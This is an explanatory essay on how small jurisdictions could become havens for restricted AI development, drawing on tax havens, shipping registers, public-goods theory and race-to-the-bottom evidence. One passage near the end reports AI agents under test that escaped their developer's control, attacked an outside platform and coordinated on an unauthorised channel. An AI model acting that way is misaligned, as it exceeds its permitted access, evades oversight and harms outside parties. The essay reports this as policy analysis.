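# Regulatory havens and defection in a world of many small jurisdictions

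## What is a regulatory haven, and why would small jurisdictions become one?

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by regulating it less than others do, while much of the harm falls outside its borders. Tax havens are a familiar example. For artificial intelligence, the worry is that most of the world could agree to limit some dangerous kind of development, such as training systems above a certain capability, and one small state could offer to host it. The developer would move there and the state would collect fees and investment, while everyone else would be exposed to a risk they had agreed to avoid.

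A jurisdiction is a territory with authority to make and enforce its own law, whether a state, a province or a special zone inside a state. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity, or its legal home, to escape a rule. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as factory smoke that drifts over a border. Defection means doing or permitting what others have agreed to refrain from, or would need to refrain from, to maintain a common limit. A state can therefore defect from a treaty it never signed. In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions successively weaken their standards because each fears losing business to the others.

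People often conflate regulatory arbitrage, havens and races to the bottom. Firms engage in arbitrage, while
governments take part in a race by loosening their rules. Tshilidzi Marwala warns of both together in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), saying that developers may leave places with burdensome safety audits and that the world risks a race to the bottom. A haven can exist without a race if other countries keep their rules and lose some business. A race can also happen without a haven. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes policymakers removing AI safeguards because they fear that the United States or China will dominate, and neither of those is a small state trying to attract firms.

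### Four things that can move

"AI will just move offshore" can mean at least four things, and each leaves the restricting country with a different grip on the problem.

The easiest thing for a firm to move is its legal seat, and shipping shows how far that can be from the rest of the business. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands keep the world's three largest ship registers, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a statistical page from the UN's trade and development body, while the largest fleets belong to owners in Greece, China and Japan. The ships still call at the same ports. Similarly, if an AI company reincorporated in Panama but kept its engineers and data centres in California, American regulators could still reach them.

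Moving the physical activity is harder, though Bitcoin mining (running specialised machines that maintain the Bitcoin ledger and earn new coins) shows that computing can move. China's share of the world's mining power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. The government cracked down that June. By the end of August the United States had the largest share, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia, according to Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021). The haven explanation only partly fits, because the United States, which gained the most, is not a small permissive state. Some miners also found it easier to hide than to leave. China's share had recovered to 21% by January 2022, after what Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes as an uptick in covert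 mining.

Customers sometimes travel to avoid a law at home. In *Circumvention tourism*, the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen uses the title phrase for patients who go abroad for a medical service that is legal there but illegal at home. The home state has no power over the foreign clinic, but it does have power over the patient, who usually comes back. Cohen asks whether domestic criminal law should apply to what the patient does abroad.

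Finally, a provider can stay in the haven and sell the service back across the border. For AI, this would mean running a model on servers in the permissive state and letting users everywhere else reach it over the internet. Trade law already distinguishes this from customer travel. *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013), a WTO introduction for trade officials, classes tele-medical advice as "cross-border trade" and the travelling patient as "consumption abroad". The importing country can respond with a market-access condition, which lets a foreign firm trade only if it meets the importer's standard. That works as long as officials can see the traffic and block it.

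Some harms from a haven can reach the restricting countries even if nobody there buys anything from it. The gravest fears about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, involve harms of this kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone design a pathogen. Import rules help only indirectly against these harms, by making the haven's business less profitable. The most important factors are where the physical activity takes place and who can stop it.

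### Why size matters

Suppose a state can earn $1 billion by hosting an activity whose expected global harm is $100 billion. (Expected harm is probability times damage, so a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected harm of $100 billion.) The expected harm to the world far exceeds the state's gain. Whether the expected harm to the state itself also exceeds its gain depends on how many of the victims live there. The table compares states with 0.01% and 20% of a world population of 8 billion.

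| | Small state | Large state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 0.01% | 20% |
| Residents | 800,000 | 1.6 billion |
| Gain from hosting | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected harm to its own residents | $10 million | $20 billion |
| Net result | gains $990 million | loses $19 billion |
| Gain per resident | $1,250 | about $0.60 |
| Harm per resident | $12.50 | $12.50 |

As the last two rows show, residents of the small state each bear the same $12.50 of expected harm as everyone else. They accept it because the gain is $1,250 each when only 800,000 people share it.

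In general, if hosting brings a gain *G*, the expected global harm is *H* and the state has a share *s* of the world's people, the state benefits on net from hosting whenever *G* > *sH*, or *s* < *G*/*H*. Here that threshold is 1%. Only about twenty countries have more than 1% of the world's people, so most existing states are "small" in this sense. One is Argentina, with roughly 0.6%, whose president, Javier Milei, has promised to leave AI unregulated, as ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026) reports.

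The calculation assumes that harm falls on people in proportion to population, wherever the activity takes place. That may be roughly right for a runaway model or a pandemic, but it is wrong for an accident that hits the neighbourhood first. If just 1% of the harm stayed with the host, that would be $1 billion, enough to cancel the whole gain. The calculation also assumes that the government cares only about its own residents, that it estimates the risk correctly, and that no other country punishes it for hosting or pays it to refuse.

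If the gain stays at $1 billion while the harm grows, the small state breaks even when the harm reaches $10 trillion, and beyond that it should refuse out of self-interest. The example therefore does not support the most extreme version of the worry, in which a tiny state knowingly hosts something likely to kill everyone, including its own citizens. The danger lies in harms between $5 billion, where the large state stops wanting the business, and $10 trillion, where the small state stops too. Mistaken beliefs are also a danger, because a small government may well rely on a risk estimate from the developer that wants to come.

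Economists have worked out this logic for pollution. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) shows that a country acting alone will set a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the global damage from each ton. If the world had ten equal countries, each would set its price at 10% of the efficient price. With countries of their actual sizes, the figure is about 12%. The model assumes that countries differ only in size and decide once, but Nordhaus notes that more elaborate models give a similar figure.

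A second mechanism favours small states. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, points out that an offshore industry draws people and money away from the rest of the economy. The amount of offshore business a haven can win depends little on the haven's size, so the gain outweighs this loss where the rest of the economy is tiny, as in the Cayman Islands, but not in a large country. Slemrod and Wilson (2006), in *Tax Competition With Parasitic Tax Havens*, reach the same conclusion using a theoretical model in which it is the smaller countries that choose to become havens.

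### Which small states succeed

Most small states are not havens, however. The best evidence on what sets the successful ones apart comes from Dharmapala and Hines (2009). *Which countries become tax havens?* compared about 40 tax havens with the rest of the world. The havens had a mean population of 1.1 million, against 33 million elsewhere, and roughly twice the income per head. Those differences were expected, but the paper also found that havens are unusually well governed. They averaged 0.73 on an index built from measures such as the rule of law and control of corruption, while other countries averaged −0.13. The index has a world average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

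Better-governed places are more likely to be tax havens, even when income and location are held constant. Among those with fewer than a million people, the estimated probability rises from 26% with Brazil's quality of government to about 61% with Portugal's. This often-quoted estimate is based on only 56 jurisdictions and is borderline statistically significant. The evidence for the same relationship is much stronger across 208 countries and territories.

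Dharmapala and Hines use credible commitment to explain why tax havens tend to be well governed. A low tax rate is worth little to an investor who expects the next government to seize the factory, so badly governed countries gain nothing by offering one and mostly do not try. American firms' investment fits this explanation. Among better-governed countries, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 6% more American investment, while among the others the tax rate made no detectable difference. The data cannot show whether good government leads countries to become havens or becoming a haven improves government, because haven status has barely changed since the early 1980s and there was no before and after to compare.

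If the pattern carries over, a credible host for frontier AI would look more like Singapore or Luxembourg than a failed state. A large data centre costs billions of dollars and its owner cannot move it if government policy changes, so the owner needs dependable courts as well as dependable electricity. This is mildly reassuring, because a rich, orderly state has banks, trade and a reputation to lose, which gives other countries leverage over it.

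This reassurance applies only to activities that need a trustworthy host. Dharmapala and Hines cite work by Joel Slemrod that found no link between a country's quality of government and its designation as a money-laundering centre. They left one haven, Liberia, out of their regressions because civil war had wrecked its government. Liberia now runs the largest ship register in the world, according to UNCTAD. Shipowners want almost nothing from Liberia except its flag, and someone looking for a lax place to run a small, cheap model for fraud may want just as little from the host country.

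Havens also respond to demand. Laffitte dated the founding offshore laws of 48 tax havens and found that they tend to appear when taxes rise in large countries nearby. A rise of one standard deviation in that outside demand increased a very small country's probability of becoming a haven by 97%, but the effect disappeared for countries larger than the smallest quarter. Becoming a haven raised annual growth in income per head by 3.4 percentage points over a decade. New havens did not have to draft their own laws, and several in the Pacific copied other havens' laws word for word. For AI, this suggests that the $1 billion in the example would rise as other jurisdictions tightened their limits, because developers would pay more for an exemption.

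### The comparison with offshore finance

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar and former intelligence analyst, made an early and full case that AI would follow money offshore. He imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from Ireland, buys data wherever privacy law is weakest, runs the algorithm in a leased data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. The scheme combines a legal seat in one place, physical activity in another and a service sold across a border, so no single regulator has authority over more than part of it.

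Nussbaum compares AI to money because both move almost instantly, both are hard to find or seize abroad, and investigators of either need help from several governments at once. Havens can also form within a country. Delaware attracts companies and South Dakota attracts trusts, and Nussbaum sees little reason to expect American states to behave differently over AI. Nussbaum's proposed remedies come from the fight against money laundering. Large technology firms would have to police their customers as banks do, and joint task forces, journalists and whistleblowers would cover the rest. Nussbaum admits that these measures "may not work very well".

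The comparison with ships is the weakest step in Nussbaum's argument. Nussbaum reasons that if owners can arbitrage something as large and trackable as a ship, software should be easier. But shipowners changed their ships' flags without moving their businesses, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power from specialised chips, which are housed in physical buildings. Nussbaum partly concedes this, noting that the most effective systems of 2023 belonged to large firms with much to lose, and bases the forecast on models becoming smaller and more widespread. The analogy is therefore strong for people who misuse modest or copied models, but much weaker for frontier developers, whom the US government could probably stop from leaving, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*.

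### A world of many small jurisdictions

Some people would like far more jurisdictions than today's 200 or so countries. They imagine thousands of city-sized territories, each with its own laws, and residents and firms choosing among them. This appeals to them because people could leave a bad government without first having to win an election, and good ideas could be shown to work in one place before others copied them. The Seasteading Institute, a nonprofit that promotes settlements at sea, hopes that floating communities will try out different forms of government. TechSpot's *Palmer Luckey plans to build a sovereign city at sea* (2026) describes that aim and a project by Luckey, the founder of the headset maker Oculus, who calls a planned ocean platform "a relief valve for ill-considered or outdated rules and regulations". Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* applies the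 argument to AI, urging nations and states to compete over their rules and using "flags of convenience" as a term of praise.

This is a good argument for rules whose costs and benefits both stay within the jurisdiction. A city that writes a bad building code mostly hurts itself, and its neighbours learn from the mistake. The argument fails when there are externalities. If 8 billion people were divided into 10,000 equal jurisdictions, each would be like the small state in the table, with 0.01% of the world's population and a net gain of $990 million from hosting. By Nordhaus's formula, each would make 0.01% of the efficient effort at restraint, compared with about 12% on average today. If all of them hosted a separate project of the same kind, and the harms simply added up, each would collect at most $1 billion and bear $100 billion in harm. All would be far better off under a common limit,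 but each could still gain $990 million by being the only one to break it.

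## When can one jurisdiction undo the restraint of all the others?

In the example of 10,000 jurisdictions, the total damage was the sum of the harms from each, so a lone defector would cause one ten-thousandth of the damage that all of them could cause together. That is about right for some dangers, but for others one defector can do nearly all the damage, and everyone else's restraint achieves very little.

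Economists study this difference as a question about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. Protection from a shared danger is one example. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by how individual efforts combine. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* participants and *X* is the protection that all of them enjoy, there are three basic rules:

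- **Summation:** *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gases work like this, because a ton counts the same wherever it comes from.
- **Weakest link:** *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ). The least careful participant sets everyone's protection.
- **Best shot:** *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ). One success is enough for all, as when a single country works out how to make a vaccine.

Suppose nine countries each contribute 5 units of effort and a tenth contributes nothing. The world gets 45 units of protection instead of 50 if protection equals the total effort (summation). It still gets 5 if protection equals the largest single effort (best shot), the same as if the tenth had also contributed 5. It gets zero if protection equals the smallest single effort (weakest link).

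Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* describes Hirshleifer's illustration of the weakest link, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each resident builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so a resident who builds a three-metre dike next to a neighbour's one-metre dike has wasted the top two metres.

The residents of Anarchia have little reason to cheat, however, because anyone who builds too low floods their own land too. Brooks reproduces a simple two-player version in which contributing costs 1 and each player receives 2 only if both contribute. If the other player contributes, you gain 1 by contributing and nothing by holding back. But players may still hold back if they doubt each other. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer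 (1989) confirmed experimentally the theory's prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

An AI haven has a different incentive, since the small state in the earlier example came out $990 million ahead by hosting.

### Restraint and the lesson of smallpox

The economist Scott Barrett treats this temptation as a problem of mutual restraint. His example, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), is chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A complete ban may make every country better off, yet each would prefer that all the others stop while it keeps using some. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if nobody defected. Barrett later made mutual restraint a separate category, alongside weakest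 link and others, in a table reproduced by the research group AI Impacts (2016). The examples of mutual restraint include bans on nuclear testing. Barrett lists the reflagging of ships under weakest link.

These categories overlap because a problem that requires mutual restraint also follows one of Hirshleifer's rules for how countries' choices combine. Ozone protection requires restraint but follows the summation rule, so a country that keeps making ozone-depleting chemicals adds only its own emissions. The worst case for AI would combine the ozone problem's temptation to defect with the dike's vulnerability to a single failure.

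Smallpox is the best real example of a weakest-link problem, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. It killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. Barrett's chapter puts foreign aid for eradication at $98 million and the benefits at about $1.35 billion a year, a return of 459 to 1 after discounting future benefits. That ratio leaves out what the affected countries spent, which the Center for Global Development, a think tank, puts at $200 million. Including that spending still gives about 150 to 1. Even the last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because doing so would end the country's own need to vaccinate.

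Smallpox eradication still nearly failed. Some states lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, and financing was hard to find (Barrett 2007, *The Smallpox Eradication Game*). *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* recounts that Brazil and many African countries at first declined to start vaccination programmes. Dedicated funding in 1967 helped change that. In Ethiopia, famine was a much bigger problem than the mild smallpox circulating there, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977.

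The countries that might have prevented smallpox eradication were poor or had more urgent problems, and money and practical help could overcome those obstacles. A haven is harder to deal with because it profits from defection. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes a case in which the world would gain from eradication but the last country has no reason to act, so the others have to change its incentives. In the earlier example, the other jurisdictions would have to pay the small state at least $990 million to refuse the business, or threaten it with losses of at least that much.

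### How the odds change with the number of jurisdictions

Suppose each of *N* jurisdictions independently has a probability *p* of permitting a banned activity. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one permits it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The middle column of the table shows this second chance when *p* is 1%.

| Number of jurisdictions | Chance of at least one defector, if independent | Chance if all defections have a shared cause |
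|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 4.9% |
| 195 (roughly today's number of countries) | 86% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 5.0% |

To keep the total risk at 10% with 195 independent countries, each would need a probability of defection below about 1 in 1,850, or about 1 in 9,500 with 1,000 jurisdictions. No plausible improvement in the average government's reliability would offset a large increase in the number of jurisdictions.

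But governments do not decide independently, because they watch each other, sign the same treaties and read the same scientific advice. To reflect this, the right-hand column assumes a 5% chance that the common agreement collapses. If it collapses, each jurisdiction defects with probability 20%, and otherwise none defects. Each jurisdiction's overall probability of defecting is still 1%, but the chance of at least one defector cannot exceed 5%, however many jurisdictions there are.

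Dependence between governments' decisions can also make defection more likely, because each refusal makes the next government's offer more valuable, as with Laffitte's tax havens. In the extreme case, some country always defects, and only which one is uncertain. If each of 195 countries has a 1% chance of defecting, the probability of at least one defector could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how their decisions are related. The higher end seems more realistic for a commercial haven, because a developer needs only one host and can keep asking.

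The calculation also assumes that every jurisdiction has the means to defect. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine countries cooling the planet by spraying sulfate particles, and suppose that only the twenty most technologically advanced nations could do it. If each of those twenty has a 1% chance of defecting, the chance that at least one does is 18%, and adding a thousand countries without the technology would not change it.

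A haven can supply the permission while a foreign developer brings the technology, but both are needed. If there is only a 10% chance that at least one capable developer could and would move, the total risk cannot exceed 10%, even if a thousand governments offer to host one. This limit would rise if the technology became cheap enough for many groups to use, which is the concern behind Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis".

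### When the most optimistic government decides

Bostrom and colleagues show that well-meaning actors can undo the restraint of others just as selfish or unreliable ones can, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several governments each want to allow a project only if it would benefit the world. None of them knows the project's true value, so each estimates it with some random error. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the government with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

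In their model, each government's estimate equals the true value *V* plus an error, and a government acts if its estimate is above zero. If a harmful project's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each government has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one government makes this mistake is about 50% with four governments and 97% with twenty. The 1% probability in the table corresponds to a much worse project, about 2.3 standard deviations below zero. The chance that at least one of 195 independent, well-meaning governments would approve it is still 86%.

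The unilateralist's curse needs different remedies from greed. Governments can share evidence before they decide, or hold a majority vote among those able to act, which in effect follows the median estimate instead of the highest. They can also discount their own optimism. In one version of the model with four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Bostrom and colleagues also see value in deferring to existing laws, but they point out that relying on national law recreates the problem between nations, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to permit the activity. A developer can seek out that country and supply the evidence it uses to make its estimate.

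Unilateral action also has defenders. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disagreed. This is a good reason not to require consensus for everything, but a much weaker one when a mistake could kill millions of people, because past dissent brought benefits in a world that survived the cases where dissent went wrong.

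The argument also applies to obstruction. If a treaty takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it, the government most pessimistic about it can block it for everyone, and a useful AI limit could fail. Governments may also disagree about whether a limit is useful. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, criticises Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods when it is unclear how many people want them. A country that rejects an AI limit may likewise believe that its refusal benefits everyone.

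### Which AI harms fit

One jurisdiction can undo the restraint of all the others if the harm crosses borders, someone there has the means to cause it, and nobody can reverse the damage in time. If any of these conditions is missing, a defector may still do harm, but the other jurisdictions' restraint still protects them.

Whether a harm crosses borders depends partly on other countries' defences. Brooks points out that a worried resident of Anarchia could build a wall around their own plot, including the side facing a careless neighbour. On a square island divided between two people, that means walling three sides instead of two. This costs more, but the resident's protection no longer depends on the neighbour. Countries can similarly protect themselves by stockpiling vaccines or securing their computer networks, although no such defence is perfect.

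Speed matters because even a reversible harm can spread before anyone responds. When China kept its SARS outbreak secret, the disease spread around the world within weeks, according to Barrett's chapter. China had no duty to report the outbreak, because the international rules of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Other mistakes are permanent from the start. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

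The table applies these conditions to several AI harms. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it.

| Harm | Does it cross borders? | Who could cause it? | Could others reverse it in time? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair decisions by a government's own AI system | Mostly no | Almost any government | Often | Local problem |
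| AI-assisted fraud | Yes | Many groups with modest models | Usually, at a cost | Summation |
| Large cyberattacks by AI agents | Yes | Groups with strong models and enough computing power | Sometimes | Between summation and weakest link |
| Release of a dangerous open-weight model | Yes | A developer or thief who has such a model | No, once copies spread | Weakest link |
| AI help with a pandemic pathogen | Yes | Users of a sufficiently capable model who also have laboratory skills | Probably not | Weakest link |
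| Loss of control over a frontier system | Yes | For now, a small number of developers | Possibly not | Weakest link among those developers |

For the local problem in the first row, having many jurisdictions may even help, because each bad decision affects fewer people. Fraud crosses borders, but one more haven only adds to existing fraud, so restraint elsewhere still reduces the total. Cyberattacks fall in between. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) analyses "weaker-link" goods, for which the least careful participants matter most but everyone else's efforts still count. Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule is the extreme case.

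A single defector is most concerning in the last three rows, where the number of people with the means to cause harm matters more than the number of jurisdictions. Splitting a country into fifty jurisdictions does not create fifty frontier developers, but it could give an existing developer fifty governments to ask for permission instead of one.

An incident in July 2026 shows that such a developer could endanger other countries without selling them anything. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were trying to get past a hacking test. About 700 of them took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked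 Hugging Face in hacking incident*). They exchanged these on a message board that nobody had authorised, according to METR (2026), an institute that evaluates AI systems and investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. One of the METR investigators told Axios that the agents continued to coordinate even after they had found the answers to the test (Axios, 2026, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

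People can investigate and repair a break-in, unlike a pandemic. This one also happened at one of the world's leading AI companies, not in a lax offshore haven, so the weakest link may be a careless developer in a large country. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype not intended for release. There was no product for another country to ban, and a rule that took effect only at release would have come too late.

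## Does competition between jurisdictions lower safety standards?

In the hosting examples so far, other countries' rules stayed fixed. A haven does far more damage if its rivals loosen their own rules in response, because the common limit then fails even in places that wanted to keep it. Economists and lawyers have debated for decades whether this happens, mostly for taxes, pollution and company law.

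### The case for a race to the bottom

Suppose two jurisdictions, A and B, compete for an industry that brings its host $10 billion a year. If their safety rules match, each gets half the industry, but if one has laxer rules, it gets all of it. Under lax rules, accidents and pollution cost the host 40% of what the industry brings in. The table shows each jurisdiction's net gain in billions of dollars, with A's gain first.

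| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A is lax** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Jurisdiction A gains by being lax whatever jurisdiction B does. If B is strict, A gets $6 billion instead of $5 billion, and if B is lax, A gets $3 billion instead of nothing. B faces the same choice, so both end up lax with $3 billion each, though they would have $5 billion each if both had stayed strict. This is a prisoners' dilemma between regulators, and it arises even though all the harm stays within the jurisdiction that causes it.

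Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, reach a similar result for many governments at once. In their model, identical jurisdictions share a fixed national stock of capital, such as factories and machines, which moves to wherever it earns the most after tax. Each government funds public services partly by taxing this capital and fears that a higher rate will drive some of it away. Let *T* be the tax rate, *K* the capital in the jurisdiction and *φ* the capital that the government expects to lose for each unit increase in the rate. The government stops expanding services when another dollar's worth would be worth this many dollars to residents:

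1 / (1 − *Tφ*/*K*)

The fraction *Tφ*/*K* is the percentage of its capital that the government expects to lose if it raises the tax by 1% of its current level. If that is 0.2%, the government stops raising the tax when another dollar of services would still be worth $1.25 to residents, so they go without some services that are worth more than they cost. But if all the governments raised their taxes together, no capital would leave, because it would have nowhere better to go.

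Safety rules raise firms' costs, so governments that fear losing firms to other jurisdictions can weaken those rules. Oates (2001) draws this conclusion about pollution standards in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*.

### The case for competition

*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) gives the classic argument on the other side. People choose a town much as shoppers choose a product, with parents looking for good schools and golfers for a municipal course. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each person can get to the mix of taxes and services they want. People also reveal their preferences when they move, whereas voters who expect a tax bill have a reason to understate what they want.

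Tiebout's model rests on seven assumptions, including that people move freely, know what every town offers and live on dividends, so jobs do not tie them down. The fifth is that one town's services neither help nor harm other towns.

Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988) extended the argument to firms and pollution. In its model, local governments try to attract capital to raise wages, and each chooses a tax on capital and an environmental standard. If the workers in each place are alike and the majority decides, each government sets the tax at zero and tightens the standard until the cost of slightly cleaner air equals what residents would pay for it, which is the efficient level.

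These governments avoid the dilemma because they can attract firms by cutting taxes, which costs them less than letting firms harm their residents. Suppose strict rules would cost the $10 billion industry $1 billion a year and prevent $4 billion of harm. A government that wants the whole industry does better to keep the rules and cut the industry's taxes by $1 billion than to drop the rules. Governments then compete over taxes instead of safety, though tax competition causes other problems.

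This reasoning depends on where the harm falls. If only 1% of the $4 billion fell on the host's residents, lax rules would cost them $40 million, much less than the tax cut would. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz, a leading critic of the race-to-the-bottom theory, rejects the race as a general argument for national standards but accepts the argument from cross-border harm.

Oates also requires that governments be able to use a full range of taxes, be too small to affect the national market for capital, and not act strategically towards their neighbours. The United States and China fail the last two conditions in AI. Thousands of small jurisdictions would come closer to meeting them, but the efficient model would become much less realistic in another way, because nearly all the harm from a dangerous AI project would fall outside the jurisdiction that permitted it.

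Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, argues that competition can produce bad rules even without a prisoners' dilemma, because officials may misjudge the risk or favour an industry over their own citizens. Swire also separates two questions that the phrase "race to the bottom" conflates: whether competition loosens rules and whether looser rules are worse.

### Evidence from company charters and factories

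The long dispute over Delaware is about whether looser company law harms shareholders. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and large firms have long favoured Delaware. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis described the states' competition for charters as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that this competition favoured managers at shareholders' expense, and called for a federal minimum standard. Ralph Winter, later a judge, replied that if a company had bad rules, its share price would fall and it would find it harder to raise money. As Swire points out, both Cary and Winter thought that competition made the rules looser.

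Later researchers compared company valuations. Robert Daines reported in 2001 that, between 1981 and 1996, Delaware companies were worth about 5% more, relative to their assets, than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. In *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004), Guhan Subramanian found a premium of only 2% to 3%, which was limited to small firms and disappeared after 1996. Larger firms, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. Cary's fears look exaggerated, but the evidence that Delaware law makes companies more valuable is weak, partly because companies choose where to incorporate and better firms may prefer Delaware.

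Even if Winter were clearly right about corporate law, little would follow for AI safety. Shareholders can sell their shares if a company's rules mistreat them, which lowers the price, but people endangered by another country's AI project have no comparable way to put pressure on it.

Pollution is a closer comparison because it harms bystanders. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. Strict rules therefore pushed some production abroad, but for the average industry, the change Levinson and Taylor attributed to regulation equalled only about 10% of the total growth in trade.

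In a regulatory race, firms move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments set their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and found both together only in rare circumstances. Oates, in *Thinking about environmental federalism*, likewise saw little systematic evidence of a race to the bottom. Magnuson, in *The Race to the Middle*, argues that states may even copy one another's mainstream rules, because companies like familiar laws and unusual ones invite federal intervention.

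Child labour in the early twentieth century is one of the exceptions. Swire recounts that industrial states in the American North were slow to restrict it because they feared losing factories to the South. A federal minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941, solved the problem.

The pollution studies may also understate how strongly an AI haven would attract developers. Pollution controls add a little to a typical factory's costs, while a ban on training above some level of capability would eliminate a developer's whole business. A developer would therefore pay much more to move than a factory would.

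### When large markets pull standards up

Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers had to meet the limits to sell in California. Other states and eventually the federal government adopted similar rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect", in which firms adopt European Union rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. Apple, for example, switched its phones to USB-C charging everywhere after the EU required it.

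Vogel's race to strictness works if the market is too valuable to abandon and the product is expensive to split into local versions. It works much better for rules about products than for rules about how firms make them. A Californian inspector can test the exhaust of an imported car but has no authority over smoke from the factory that built it. For this reason, Swire argues that the race to strictness covers only a small part of environmental law.

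The same limit applies to AI models that a developer trains abroad and never sells, like the OpenAI prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face.

### Flags of convenience

Shipping is the closest real case to the haven problem, because small states host a mobile business and other countries suffer many of the accidents. A ship follows the law of the country whose flag it flies. Most leading registers are "open", meaning they accept foreign-owned ships with few nationality requirements, as *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* explains. Critics call them flags of convenience.

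Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2026, according to UNCTAD. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the ten largest open registers' share of the fleet at 55%. The Greek-owned fleet is large, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag.

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and broke into three parts, spilling more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. France suffered the pollution, although the ship's registration fees had gone to Liberia. The steering gear had failed, but Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* also cites poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management as causes.

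Several European maritime authorities had just drafted an agreement to check living and working conditions on ships. Public anger over the spill pushed them to cover safety and pollution as well, according to a history by the Paris MoU, the organisation they went on to form. Fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum in January 1982, and the organisation now has 27 member authorities.

The memorandum is a backstop rule, which lets other countries act when the country with first responsibility does not. The flag state still has the main duty to keep its ships safe, but inspectors in any member's port can check a foreign ship against international conventions. The amended text in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* sets out how this works:

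- Each ship has a risk profile, which determines how often and how thoroughly inspectors examine it.
- If they find a clear hazard, they can detain the ship until the owner fixes it. The owner also pays for the inspection.
- Members should ban a ship after more than two detentions within 36 months if its flag is on the organisation's black list of poor performers. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second twelve and the third 24.
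- Ships from countries that have not signed a convention get no better treatment than ships from those that have.

The last rule means that a flag state cannot protect its ships by staying out of a treaty. The members also had to keep from lowering their own standards to compete with each other, because a strict port could lose traffic to a lax one nearby. The memorandum mentions this danger in its preamble and sets an annual inspection commitment for every member.

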